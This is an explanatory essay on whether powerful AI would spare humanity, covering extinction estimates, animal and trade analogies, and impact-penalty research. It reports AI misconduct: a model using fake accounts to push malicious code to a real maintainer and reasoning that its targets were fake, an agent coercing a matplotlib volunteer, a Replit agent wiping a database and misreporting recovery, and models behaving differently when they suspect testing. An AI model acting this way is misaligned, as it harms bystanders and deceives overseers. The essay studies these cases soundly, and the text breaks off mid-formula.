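Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked for numbers in a comment under Soares's essay. He guessed that killing humanity would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Earth's share of the Sun's light, 4.5 parts in ten billion, falls within that range. The other main loss from sparing humanity would be time, because keeping Earth habitable would slow the AI's expansion into space. Christiano guessed a delay of about a month. The expansion of the universe puts about one in five billion of the galaxies we could reach out of range each year, so a month's delay would lose the AI about one in sixty billion, also within his range.

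A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, and Christiano observes that we spend far more than this on things we care about only slightly, such as protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods we doubt exist. If an AI had even faint preferences of this kind about the civilisation that built it, they would outweigh what it would save by killing us. Since training is messy and most minds probably have many preferences, he does not see how anyone could be confident that an AI would have none about humans.

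Christiano still gave around a 50 per cent chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths. AIs at war with each other might need to grab resources fast, and weak AIs might kill people because they had no gentler way to control them. In both cases *c* is temporarily much larger than a billionth. An AI might also dislike people, or want the Earth for something. Another commenter in the same discussion gave a 50 per cent chance that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and a one-in-three chance that it would kill everyone, but later lowered both estimates. Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that a large fraction of humanity would die but probably not all of it. He adds that whether people expect 25 or 90 per cent of humanity to die should make little difference to what they do about it.

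Yudkowsky accepts that a tiny amount of care would save us, but denies that it is any easier to produce than a lot. According to a published transcript of a question session for the podcast Bankless, he compared it to running Windows 11 now and then on a computer that otherwise uses an old operating system, which would still require someone to write all of Windows 11.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), explains why they think few of the ways an AI might care about people would turn out well for humanity. Suppose an AI devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, including someone's wish for humanity to end. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. Or it might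 improve humans first, as conservationists with enough power might edit out parasites that eat their hosts alive. The AI's other preferences could distort any preference it had for keeping humans.

The Windows comparison is weaker than it looks, because a system trained on human writing already has a detailed idea of what people want. Its designers still have to connect that idea to the system's goals, which may be very hard, but they do not have to write it from scratch. Yudkowsky and Soares's examples are better, but several describe bad lives rather than extinction, and Christiano was arguing about whether people would survive. Soares replied that he does not count an "improved" copy of humanity as survival, and that he was not ruling out a small future for us on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. He cares more about what happens to the rest of the universe. A commenter answered that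 most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed.

Christiano's figures also leave out how much the AI values each extra unit of energy, which determines whether giving up a tiny share is a tiny sacrifice. Let *R* be the AI's total energy and *e* the part it gives up for us. If it values every unit equally, the sacrifice is proportional to *e* and does not depend on *R*, so the AI would lose as much by giving up Earth's sunlight if it had a billion stars as if it had one. If the value of energy grows with the logarithm of *R*, so that each doubling is worth the same, the sacrifice is about *e*/*R*. For Earth's sunlight, that is 4.5 parts in ten billion for an AI with one star, and a billion times less for an AI with a billion stars.

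Arnault is more like the second AI, since he would barely notice losing $77. Nobody yet knows whether a superintelligence's goals would work this way, but most human wants do, which makes it easy to assume that a rich AI would give up small amounts to others.

### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

Some critics think the anthill and the motorway are a poor analogy, because creatures of very unequal power usually get along. Often each side is useful to the other. Humans could probably wipe out honeybees but protect them instead, because bees pollinate crops. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves hunt rodents and wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. Other pairs avoid each other, as swimmers and jellyfish do. Most often the stronger side ignores the weaker and does it no damage, which is roughly how people treat most sea life. The critics add that greater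 capability would make it easier for an AI to avoid us as well as to kill us, so greater capability is no reason to expect the worse outcome.

Counting relationships this way favours the peaceful ones. Most sea creatures live where people don't want to build anything, and the air guns showed how quickly indifference can become dangerous when people want something from the same water. The count also leaves out extinct species such as New Zealand's moa, giant flightless birds that died out within about two centuries of the first people's arrival.

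Greater capability does make it easier for an agent to avoid harming others, but it also lets the agent use more things. People with stone axes left most anthills alone because they could not flood valleys. A more capable agent is also better at replacing its helpers. Honeybees would lose much of their protection if somebody invented a cheap machine to pollinate almonds. Jellyfish have more durable protection because they sting, but stinging protects them only while people find it easier to swim around them than to get rid of them.

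The critics are right that indifference alone harms nobody. An AI with no interest in us endangers us only if it wants something we need or does something large nearby, so their case is strongest against the first premise.

### Whether such an AI is coming

As of autumn 2026, people are still publicly debating whether anyone will build an AI that satisfies the first premise. At one extreme, MIRI said in 2025 that its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. At the other extreme, some people think superintelligence is not in prospect and that talk of anthills distracts from what AI is already doing.

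A reader who works on AI in Silicon Valley made a version of this second case in reply to Stephenson. The reader argued that almost every technology improves rapidly and then levels off, which is why nobody lives on Mars, and that AI might level off as a lifelike but lifeless imitation of intelligence. The reader thought this far more probable than a superintelligence that turns the planet into a paperclip factory.

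AI has improved a great deal since then, which makes an early plateau less likely. Even if progress levels off, it need not do so at human ability. MIRI gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go from scratch and played far better than any human within three days. But Go is a single game with fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike running a civilisation.

The Silicon Valley reader worried that even if AI reached a plateau, wages for most work would collapse, and the few companies or governments that could afford the most powerful AI would use it to outwit everyone else. These companies and governments would have no reason to build a superintelligence, because it would compete with them. Kulveit and colleagues have a similar worry, which requires only AI that does most jobs more cheaply than people can.

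## How present AI systems treat people outside their task

AI agents already encounter people who have nothing to do with their tasks, and researchers have studied in detail some of the encounters that went badly. The best documented began in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well several models could hack. Each model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the filters that normally block hacking. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems.

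AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 actions against real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried the permitted routes first and failed. It then guessed that the target network used software from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and chose a small project whose maintainer had no connection with the test. It submitted a change containing malicious code and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. When a reviewer pointed out problems, Mythos 5 called them an honest mistake, pretended to fix them and tried again. It continued until the run reached its length limit.

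The maintainer never accepted the change, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that nobody was harmed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 did something outside the test that affected real people or organisations.

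Mythos 5 had detected the maintainer, since it had read their profile and written to them, but it may not have recognized them as a real person. In its notes it called the people it was attacking "personas", as if the testers had invented them. When AISI first disclosed the incident, it did not know "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). If Mythos 5 had good reason to think the maintainer was fictional, it was in the position of the shipwrecked sailor who treads on a Lilliputian in the dark.

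### Telling the model that the target is real

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident. An agent on a long task regularly replaces its history with a summary, which is called compaction. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They also added up to 16 clarifications, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real human unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet.

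The researchers used each version of the summary in two ways. In some runs, Mythos 5 carried on with its task while another program made up the replies from websites, so that nobody could be hurt. In others, they asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the rules allowed it.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Its attack rate did not change. With all 16, it still went on attacking in 25 runs out of 25. (A sample that small can't rule out a slight effect, since the true rate of stopping could be as high as 11 per cent, and the count includes runs in which it only prepared an attack.)

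The researchers then added a section to the summary headed DO NOT ATTACK, and Mythos 5 attacked in three runs out of 25. Järviniemi and colleagues rightly find those three runs worrying. But the order stopped most of the runs, whereas sixteen facts about the maintainer had not stopped any. Mythos 5 was therefore able to change course, but did not do so when given information that a real person would suffer. This is what one would expect if the maintainer's interests had little weight in its choices, whatever it answered when asked.

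### Reasons for not recognising someone

In the runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers also asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. The longer it worked, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. This suggests that Mythos 5 did not simply recognise the maintainer and attack anyway.

Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for this conclusion. The most common, in 90 per cent of answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, so its maintainer must be a bot or a planted lure, but many human programmers keep such a file. In 12 per cent of answers, Mythos 5 cited the computer's clock, which showed 2026, a date it took to be made up. Occasionally it cited a message it had posted itself. Another argument, in 17 per cent of answers,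 was that a responsible test would never send a model to attack a stranger, so the maintainer could not be a stranger. The premise is true, but Mythos 5 should have concluded from it that the attack was not part of the test.

All 15 arguments favored the conclusion that the maintainer was not real, and the researchers found no clearly invalid argument for the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than less capable models from the same company, so poor reasoning ability does not explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task, though they can't confirm this without access to the training. People reason in much the same way when they excuse themselves for killing dust mites.

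Often the models attacked without mentioning harm at all, let alone excusing it. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which the model attacked. This may explain much of the gap between answers and actions, because a model that is asked directly about harm has to consider it, while in a hacking exercise it has to think of the subject unprompted. A model can also have a fact in its summary without using it. Some models, however, may have taken harm into account without writing it down.

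This is closer to indifference than to unwitting harm, because Mythos 5 had the information and quickly drew the right conclusion from it when someone asked. The same conduct by a person would probably count as reckless in law.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a cleaner example of failed recognition, describing four other tests in which Claude models broke into real systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The models therefore had an excuse similar to that of the nurse with the mislabelled bottle. Even so, Anthropic found that when Mythos 5 was involved, its reasoning again leaned towards treating its targets as simulated.

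Recognizing that someone is a person and not just an obstacle can also make an agent more harmful, because it can then attack that person's reputation. Early in 2026, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs, turned down a change proposed by an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer, which Anthropic describes as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision.

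### Whether newer models have improved

Mythos 5 was the worst of the models tested, but not the only one to act this way. In the replay, Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also frequently continued the attack in circumstances where they answered that it would harm real people. Only Opus 5.5 never did. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Models that did stop usually did not undo what they had already done to the maintainer.

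To find out how general the behaviour was, the AISI team wrote 100 other simulated hacking exercises. Each started with a summary of failed attempts and gave the model a chance to attack somebody outside the exercise. The table shows how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason that appeared in their reasoning when they did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
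|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |

GPT-5.5 scored zero mostly because it held back when it ran into difficulties or expected them, so it might attack if it were better at hacking. The zero for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs it used up its memory for the task before the exercise ended.

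Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less than it did. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, XenoSpectrum reports, but AISI does not rule out that the newer models were better at recognising a test. They raised the possibility that they were being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, attacked more often than its two predecessors.

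Suspicion can also have the opposite effect, as GPT-6 Astra shows. A model has a reason to behave well if it thinks its conduct is being judged, but less reason if it thinks the people around it are fake. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning stated that the results it was getting back were fabricated, which in these exercises they were. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do to a person it took to be real. Such beliefs also appear in real work, where they are false. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76 per cent for how often they occur in the company's own everyday use of its models.

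cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic found signs that awareness of being tested had affected a choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. Anthropic published little about whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Until someone measures that, a low attack rate in a test is only modest evidence about how a model treats strangers in real use.

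### Agents that did not register what they destroyed

Some accidents happen because an agent does not check the effects of its actions. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Gemini CLI, a Google agent that types commands on a user's computer, to move some files into a new folder. By Gupta's reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. It then moved the files one at a time to a place that did not exist, and the computer gave each of them the same name, so each file overwrote the last. The agent did not detect that it was destroying files. It could have found out by listing the contents of the folder, which takes a fraction of a second.

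In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an AI agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model operate someone's accounts, and it had done this task well on a small practice inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its history into a summary, which left out the instruction to wait. It began deleting emails. Yue told it to stop from her phone, but this had no effect, and she had to run to her computer. The short summaries that Chittepu and colleagues tested, where the missing item was a sleeping cat, posed the same danger.

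In a different kind of deletion, also in July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit wiped a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives while working for the investor Jason Lemkin. It did this even though it still had access to Lemkin's instruction to change nothing without permission. It also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data.

A simple check might have saved Gupta's files, and a better summary might have saved Yue's emails. Neither would have helped the maintainer on GitHub, since Mythos 5 already had all the information it needed. Gupta and Yue were also the agents' own users, who noticed the damage quickly and could complain, while an outsider may never find out which agent was responsible.

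### Tests of harm along the way

Researchers have also tested whether agents cause harm while doing ordinary jobs. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani and colleagues (2025) gave nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, 90 tasks on a simulated desktop computer. Some tasks looked harmless only out of context, some were ambiguous, and others were contradictory or impossible. On average, the models went ahead anyway in 80.8 per cent of cases. That figure includes much behaviour that was foolish rather than harmful, so it is not a rate of harm to outsiders. The researchers also saw agents reason correctly about a problem and then act against that reasoning. Instructions to be careful lowered the rate, but not to near zero.

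*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating the four steps. A model plays a manager who must choose between an option that meets a business target but hurts people and a safer one that does worse on the target. In a matching set of cases, the harmful option damages only objects. This set identifies models that would be ineffective managers because they avoid every kind of damage. Many leading models often chose to hurt people, and others were too cautious about damaging objects. The models' ratings of how harmful the options were agreed with those of human judges, so the harmful choices came from giving the harm too little weight rather than from failing to recognise it.

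Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) reported a similar mismatch in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. In each of their 40 scenarios, an agent was under pressure to meet a performance target, and breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule made the target easier to reach. Violation rates across 12 models ranged from 1.3 to 71.4 per cent, with nine models between 30 and 50 per cent. The most capable models did not reliably have the lowest rates. The models often identified their own actions as unethical when asked separately to judge them.

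All of these tests put the agent's goal in conflict with somebody's interests, so the rates measure how models behave when a conflict arises, not how often one does. Such conflicts are rare in most office work. AISI's exercises were unusually hard in this respect. Some of the original ones mistakenly put the network that led to the solution off limits, which gave the agent the strongest reason to look outside the rules, because it couldn't succeed within them. Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with this flaw.

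### Teams in which nobody checks

Companies increasingly use several agents together. These teams can act less safely than a single agent, as Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams*, even though several agents ought to have more chances to notice a bystander. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored a problem or passed it off.

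This pattern is well known in people. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard over an intercom what sounded like someone having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent went for help before the voice was cut off, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening. The agents may have different motives from the students. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about how people divide up work, and an agent whose instructions describe one narrow role may treat everything else as a colleague's job.

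Srinivasan and colleagues let agents talk in a group chat and criticise each other's work, but neither reliably helped. Naming one agent as safety lead did, and so did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the others. As with the order in the AISI replay, the agents behaved better once something explicitly made them responsible for the problem. However, a safety lead can only protect people whom somebody thought to include in its job.

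### What models say about animals

Animals are a better test than people of how a model treats beings that can do nothing for it, because people are not much weaker than today's models and developers train models at length to be considerate to people. *What do Large Language Models Say About Animals?* (Kanepajs, Basu and colleagues, 2025) introduced AnimalHarmBench, a set of 1,850 questions taken from the titles of Reddit posts and 2,500 written by combining 50 kinds of animal with 50 situations. Other language models judge whether each answer makes harm to animals more or less likely. Scores varied with the model, the situation and the kind of animal. A second version scores answers on 13 qualities, including whether the model takes the number of animals into account and whether it is cautious about unfamiliar beings that might be sentient.

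*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) used 1,003 statements to test whether models notice when someone treats animals as less important because of their species. The models usually noticed but rarely condemned it. They often justified harming farm animals but refused to justify harming other animals, much as many people would. When they had to choose, they were more likely than people to save one human over several animals. However, they tended to favour an animal described as more mentally capable than the human. The paper tentatively suggests that the models may give more weight to mental capacity than to species. If much more capable minds applied the same rule, humans would be at a disadvantage.

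These are answers to questions, and the AISI replay is a reason not to rely on them. An agent ordering eggs for a canteen works from a price list, with no question to draw its attention to the hens. Companies can also train a model to give kind answers more easily than they can train it to act kindly in every job, and a language model judging the answers may reward them for using the right phrases. Travel Agent Compassion, a newer benchmark, avoids some of these problems by never raising the subject of animal welfare. The agent's task is to buy tickets for a user's day out, and the benchmark records whether it picks an attraction that exploits animals.

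## Signals, trade and precautions

The hens that lay a canteen's eggs cannot communicate with the agent that orders the eggs, but people can talk to AI systems. Besides screaming, as Gulliver did in the cornfield, people can offer something in exchange for their safety. The larger party can also take precautions that protect the smaller one even when it stays silent.

### Trading with ants

When someone suggests that a powerful AI might trade with humans instead of killing them, a common answer is that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), who writes about the future of AI for AI Impacts, agrees that we don't, but points out that ants could provide services we can't take by force. They could clear blocked pipes, mend cracks, chase off other insects, or leave a kitchen before its owner goes out to buy poison. She therefore thinks most people are wrong to assume that we don't trade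 with ants because they have nothing we couldn't simply take.

Grace estimates that a million ants could clean a small cafeteria's floor for about $5 a day. Light cleaning by people costs around $35 an hour in the United States. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms of food, or about $3 worth of sugar. Grace raises the pay to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants takes perhaps three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram carcass, or about 70 grams a day, and a small cafeteria probably drops less than 50 grams of crumbs.

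These figures aren't quite consistent. A million ants eating 2 kilograms a day would finish the carcass in less than a day, so a colony that took three weeks probably had closer to 35,000 ants. Sugar for that many would cost about 10 cents. The ants would also eat the crumbs, as they already do without being paid. In 2014 researchers at North Carolina State University estimated that ants and other small creatures on the planted strips of two Manhattan streets could eat the equivalent of 60,000 hot dogs a year. But people have no way to ask ants to clean the floors and stay off the tables.

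Grace concludes that poor communication is what prevents this kind of trade. Nobody can explain to ants which jobs need doing or offer to pay for them, and ants may lack the concepts to understand a bargain, or the memory to keep one made five minutes earlier. Even a crude bargain would benefit both sides. For example, if all the ants left the house at once, the owner could put a plate of honey in the garden for them. The comparison with ants fails here because AI systems can communicate with us. An AI might have many ideas that we could never follow, but it would need few of them to say "go over there and we won't kill you". The Lilliputians get a similar warning before Gulliver walks through their streets.

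Trade can protect a smaller party even if the larger one does not care about its interests, because the larger party loses something by harming it. Trade also requires little shared language. The greater honeyguide, an African bird, leads people to wild bees' nests, where people take the honey and the bird eats the wax. Honey hunters in northern Mozambique call the birds with a trill and a grunt. Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues found in 2016 that this call raised the chance of finding a nest from about 17 per cent with other sounds to 54 per cent. But the birds have reportedly stopped guiding people in places where people have given up collecting wild honey.

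AI agents already pay people to do things for them. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets agents post jobs for humans. By December, its *Hire humans for any task* was advertising more than 787,000 profiles. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 of the marketplace's posts and found that 32.7 per cent had arrived through channels meant for software, though people can use those too. The median pay was $25 per worker. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes an agent that was helping to run a convention, noticed the beer was running low, and paid someone to deliver more. Agents hire people mainly because the agents have no bodies, and a cheap enough robot could have delivered the beer instead.

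### When the help is no longer needed

Grace concedes that AI may one day do everything people can do. She argues only that this need not happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, and that people might keep some niche uses for a while.

The best reply to Grace accepts that humans and AI can talk to each other. But trade also requires the weaker side to keep its promises and do some useful job reliably, and the stronger side to have no cheaper way to get that job done. In the cafeteria example, machines already threaten to replace the ants. A robot vacuum cleaner that costs $500 and lasts three years costs about 46 cents a day, far below Grace's $5. The smaller colony might still win the contract at 10 cents a day, but ants can't work for less than the cost of their food, so a robot that cost less than about $115 would permanently undercut them.

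The law of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in 1817, seems to guarantee everyone a place in trade. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Yudkowsky's essay about the Dyson sphere illustrates this with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each makes 30 of both for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. Instead, Freedonia could make 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania could make 45 hot dogs, and they could swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Both would still end up with 30 of each, but Freedonia would work only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

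Yudkowsky points out that this arithmetic assumes both countries will continue to exist. It shows who should do which job, but not whether the pay will keep a worker alive. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the same point about the horses that cars replaced. Horses could still have done useful work, but for most of them it would not have paid for their hay.

We can estimate the same limit for people. Crops that turn half a per cent of sunlight into food need about 20 kilowatts of sunlight to feed one person. Solar panels that converted a fifth of that light would supply 4 kilowatts of electricity, enough for two or three of the most powerful AI chips of 2025. An AI that cared only about output would keep a person alive only if that person did more for it than those chips could, and chips improve every year.

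Trade also requires that each side can refuse. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* observes that the countries in Ricardo's model own themselves and can go back to making everything at home, whereas a horse never agreed to pull a cart and cannot quit. A party that can force another to work does not need to offer it good terms. This is a problem for Grace's view that poor communication is the main barrier to trade. People communicate fairly well with dogs but own and breed them and rarely bargain with them, and slave owners usually shared a language with the people they enslaved.

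A commenter on *Comparative advantage and AI* agrees with Grace that trade usually depends more on whether the parties can coordinate than on which is stronger, and argues that people would make deals with mosquitoes if mosquitoes could keep their side. An obvious objection, also raised in the discussion, is that people will soon be able to kill every mosquito and might do so even if trade were possible.

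At present, people can refuse to cooperate with AI systems, and the law backs them up. If their wages collapsed, they could live on tax-funded benefits or a share of AI companies' profits, as *On comparative advantage and AGI* suggests. But someone would have to enforce their claims to this income. Pensioners can count on their income without having anything to sell because courts and governments protect it.

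### Sweeping the path

Jainism, an Indian religion with four or five million followers, has detailed practices for avoiding harm to small creatures. Jain monks and nuns carry a soft brush, made of wool in one of the two main sects and of shed peacock feathers in the other, to clear insects from their path and from where they are about to sit. They watch the ground about two metres ahead as they walk. During the rainy season they stay in one place for four months, because the ground is then full of insects and new shoots. Lay Jains traditionally strain their drinking water through cloth and return whatever the cloth catches to the well or river.

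These rules apply whether or not anyone has detected an insect. A nun brushes the floor even when it looks empty, just as a captain under a seasonal speed limit slows down whether or not there is a whale ahead. The Jain philosopher Kundakunda wrote that a careless person is guilty of violence whether or not a creature dies, while a careful person is not guilty merely because one does. This is stricter than Learned Hand's test of negligence, since a court will not award damages when nobody has been harmed.

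A rule like this costs something even when nobody is there. Suppose that a precaution costs *c*, that a check costs *k*, and that the chance of finding somebody is *p*. Someone who always takes the precaution pays *c*. Someone who checks first, with a check that never misses, pays *k* + *pc* on average. The fixed rule is therefore cheaper when

*k* > (1 − *p*)*c*.

Brushing a floor is hardly more work than inspecting it for ants, so the nun is better off brushing. A cheap, reliable whale detector would be worth having on a ship that loses hours by slowing down. But real checks miss things, and they miss more the smaller the creature is, which is a reason to prefer the rule.

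The strictest rules also burden people who do not follow them. Jain monks and nuns do not farm or cook, and they drink water that someone else has boiled, which kills the organisms in it. Lay families do this work and so take on some of the harm. Jain teaching allows for this by asking less of householders, who should not deliberately kill animals but may use plants, water and fire as far as ordinary life requires. A community can support a few thousand people who live by the strict rules, but it could not support everyone living that way.

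The brush and the cloth also have physical limits. In a trial in Bangladesh that Rita Colwell and colleagues reported in 2003, villagers filtered their water to protect their own health, using old sari cloth folded at least four times, which catches particles larger than about 20 micrometres. The cloth held back most copepods, which carry cholera bacteria, and cholera cases fell by nearly half. Loose bacteria are about a micrometre long and pass through, so a filter like this protects creatures somewhat too small to see, but not far smaller ones.

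A Jain nun who sweeps the floor with a brush before she steps has already decided that small creatures matter. An agent with limited attention ignores whatever falls below its attention threshold, but the nun can protect an ant without finding that particular ant important enough to notice. The practice depends entirely on her earlier decision, because nobody would carry a brush all day to protect creatures they think don't count.

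### A penalty for changing things

The designers of an AI agent could try to build in similar caution without first working out who might be in its way. An impact measure is a penalty added to an agent's objective for changing the world more than its task needs. Researchers worked on the idea mainly between 2016 and 2022. In a 2016 paper, Dario Amodei and colleagues warned that an objective which covers one aspect of the world "may implicitly express indifference" to everything else, so that an agent might cause major disruption for a tiny gain. In its simplest form, the remedy is

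score = reward − *b* × impact,

where *b* is a number that the designers choose. The agent then picks the action with the highest score.

Impact is harder to define. If an agent compares the world with its starting state, it will count the moving hands of a clock, and everything other people do, as changes to prevent. If it compares the world with what would have happened had it never acted, it may undo its own good work. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, found both problems in small simulated worlds. An agent using the first comparison blocked a pallet on its way to a person. Agents using the second earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back on the belt to break, because it would have broken without them.

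Turner and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. They also measure impact by what the agent could still achieve afterwards. The designers supply a set of other goals, and the impact of an action *a* is

average over all other goals *i* of | *Qᵢ*(*a*) − *Qᵢ*(nothing) |,

where *Qᵢ*(*a*) is the most reward the agent could expect from then on if it took action *a* and afterwards pursued goal *i* as well as possible. (Turner and colleagues add up the changes and divide by the total that the agent could achieve after doing nothing, which works in much the same way.) Breaking a vase spoils every goal that involves the vase, and spilling paint spoils every goal that needs a clean floor. An agent that keeps many goals within reach will therefore usually avoid such damage, though nobody has told it that vases matter.

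Imagine a household robot carrying a cup of tea across a room. The direct route is worth 10, but the robot would knock over a vase full of water. A slower detour is worth 8. The table shows how much the robot could later achieve on four other goals.

| Other goal | After doing nothing | After the direct route | After the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show visitors the vase | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Keep the carpet dry | 10 | 5 | 10 |
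| Fetch things from the far shelf | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Wind the clock | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The direct route changes the four figures by 10, 5, 1 and 0, so its impact is 4. The detour's impact is 0. The direct route scores 10 − 4*b* and the detour scores 8, so the robot takes the detour whenever *b* is greater than 0.5.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five grid worlds of this kind. In one, an ordinary learning agent went straight for its goal and bumped into a person pacing back and forth. The full version of their agent avoided the side effect in all five. The other goals were random, and the standard number was 30, but five were enough, which suggests that the things an agent can achieve rise and fall together. When the penalty was too large, with a weight above 1, the agent never reached its goal, because doing so would have ended the episode and with it the chance to achieve anything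 else.

The penalty counts gains in the agent's ability to pursue other goals as well as losses. If it counted only losses, the agent could avoid being switched off without penalty, since staying on increases that ability. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, adds that an agent penalized for gains as well has an incentive not to amass power or improve itself. An agent that followed the rule would not, by its own efforts, widen the gap in capability between itself and weaker agents.

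### What the penalty misses

Suppose that a kitten is asleep under a rug on the detour, and that the robot's model of the room does not include the kitten. According to the model, walking over the rug changes nothing the robot could achieve, so the impact is still 0 and the detour still scores 8. Raising *b* makes no difference, because *b* multiplies zero. The penalty has made things worse for the kitten, since without it the robot would have taken the direct route and broken only the vase.

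If the model did include the kitten, the designers could add a fifth goal, playing with the kitten, whose value would fall from 10 to 0 after the detour. Averaging over five goals would then give the detour an impact of 2 and the direct route an impact of 3.2. With *b* at 1, the detour would score 6 and the direct route 6.8, so the robot would break the vase and spare the kitten.

With random goals, designers don't have to list everything worth protecting, but the goals can depend only on things the agent represents. Most of the agents that Turner and colleagues compared had perfect models of their tiny worlds, which included the pacing person's exact position. A real agent's model leaves things out, including whatever falls below its attention threshold, so the penalty can't account for them.

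Even with a perfect model, the measure does not account for anyone's interests. A hermit's death adds nothing to the penalty if it would not affect any of the agent's possible goals. Pulling a drowning child out of a pond could count as a large impact, because the child's survival changes what the agent could do next. The measure cannot distinguish a rescue from an assault. It restrains the agent without making it recognize others' interests or give them weight, which is useful when designers do not know what the agent ought to care about.

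### Side effects since 2022

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) returned to the method near the end of this line of work, when the field was turning to language models. The method was badly suited to them. A computer can work out the best course of action for 30 goals on a small grid, but not in a company's email system.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give this as one of three weaknesses of the original. The others are that it offers no principled way to choose *b* and no guarantee about how often things will go wrong. They replace the other goals with overseers, which can be smaller AI models or simple checks, and which score each action the agent proposes. The penalty for an action is the total difference between these scores and the scores for a cautious default, such as doing nothing. After every action, the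 system adjusts *b*:

new *b* = old *b* + η × (loss − target),

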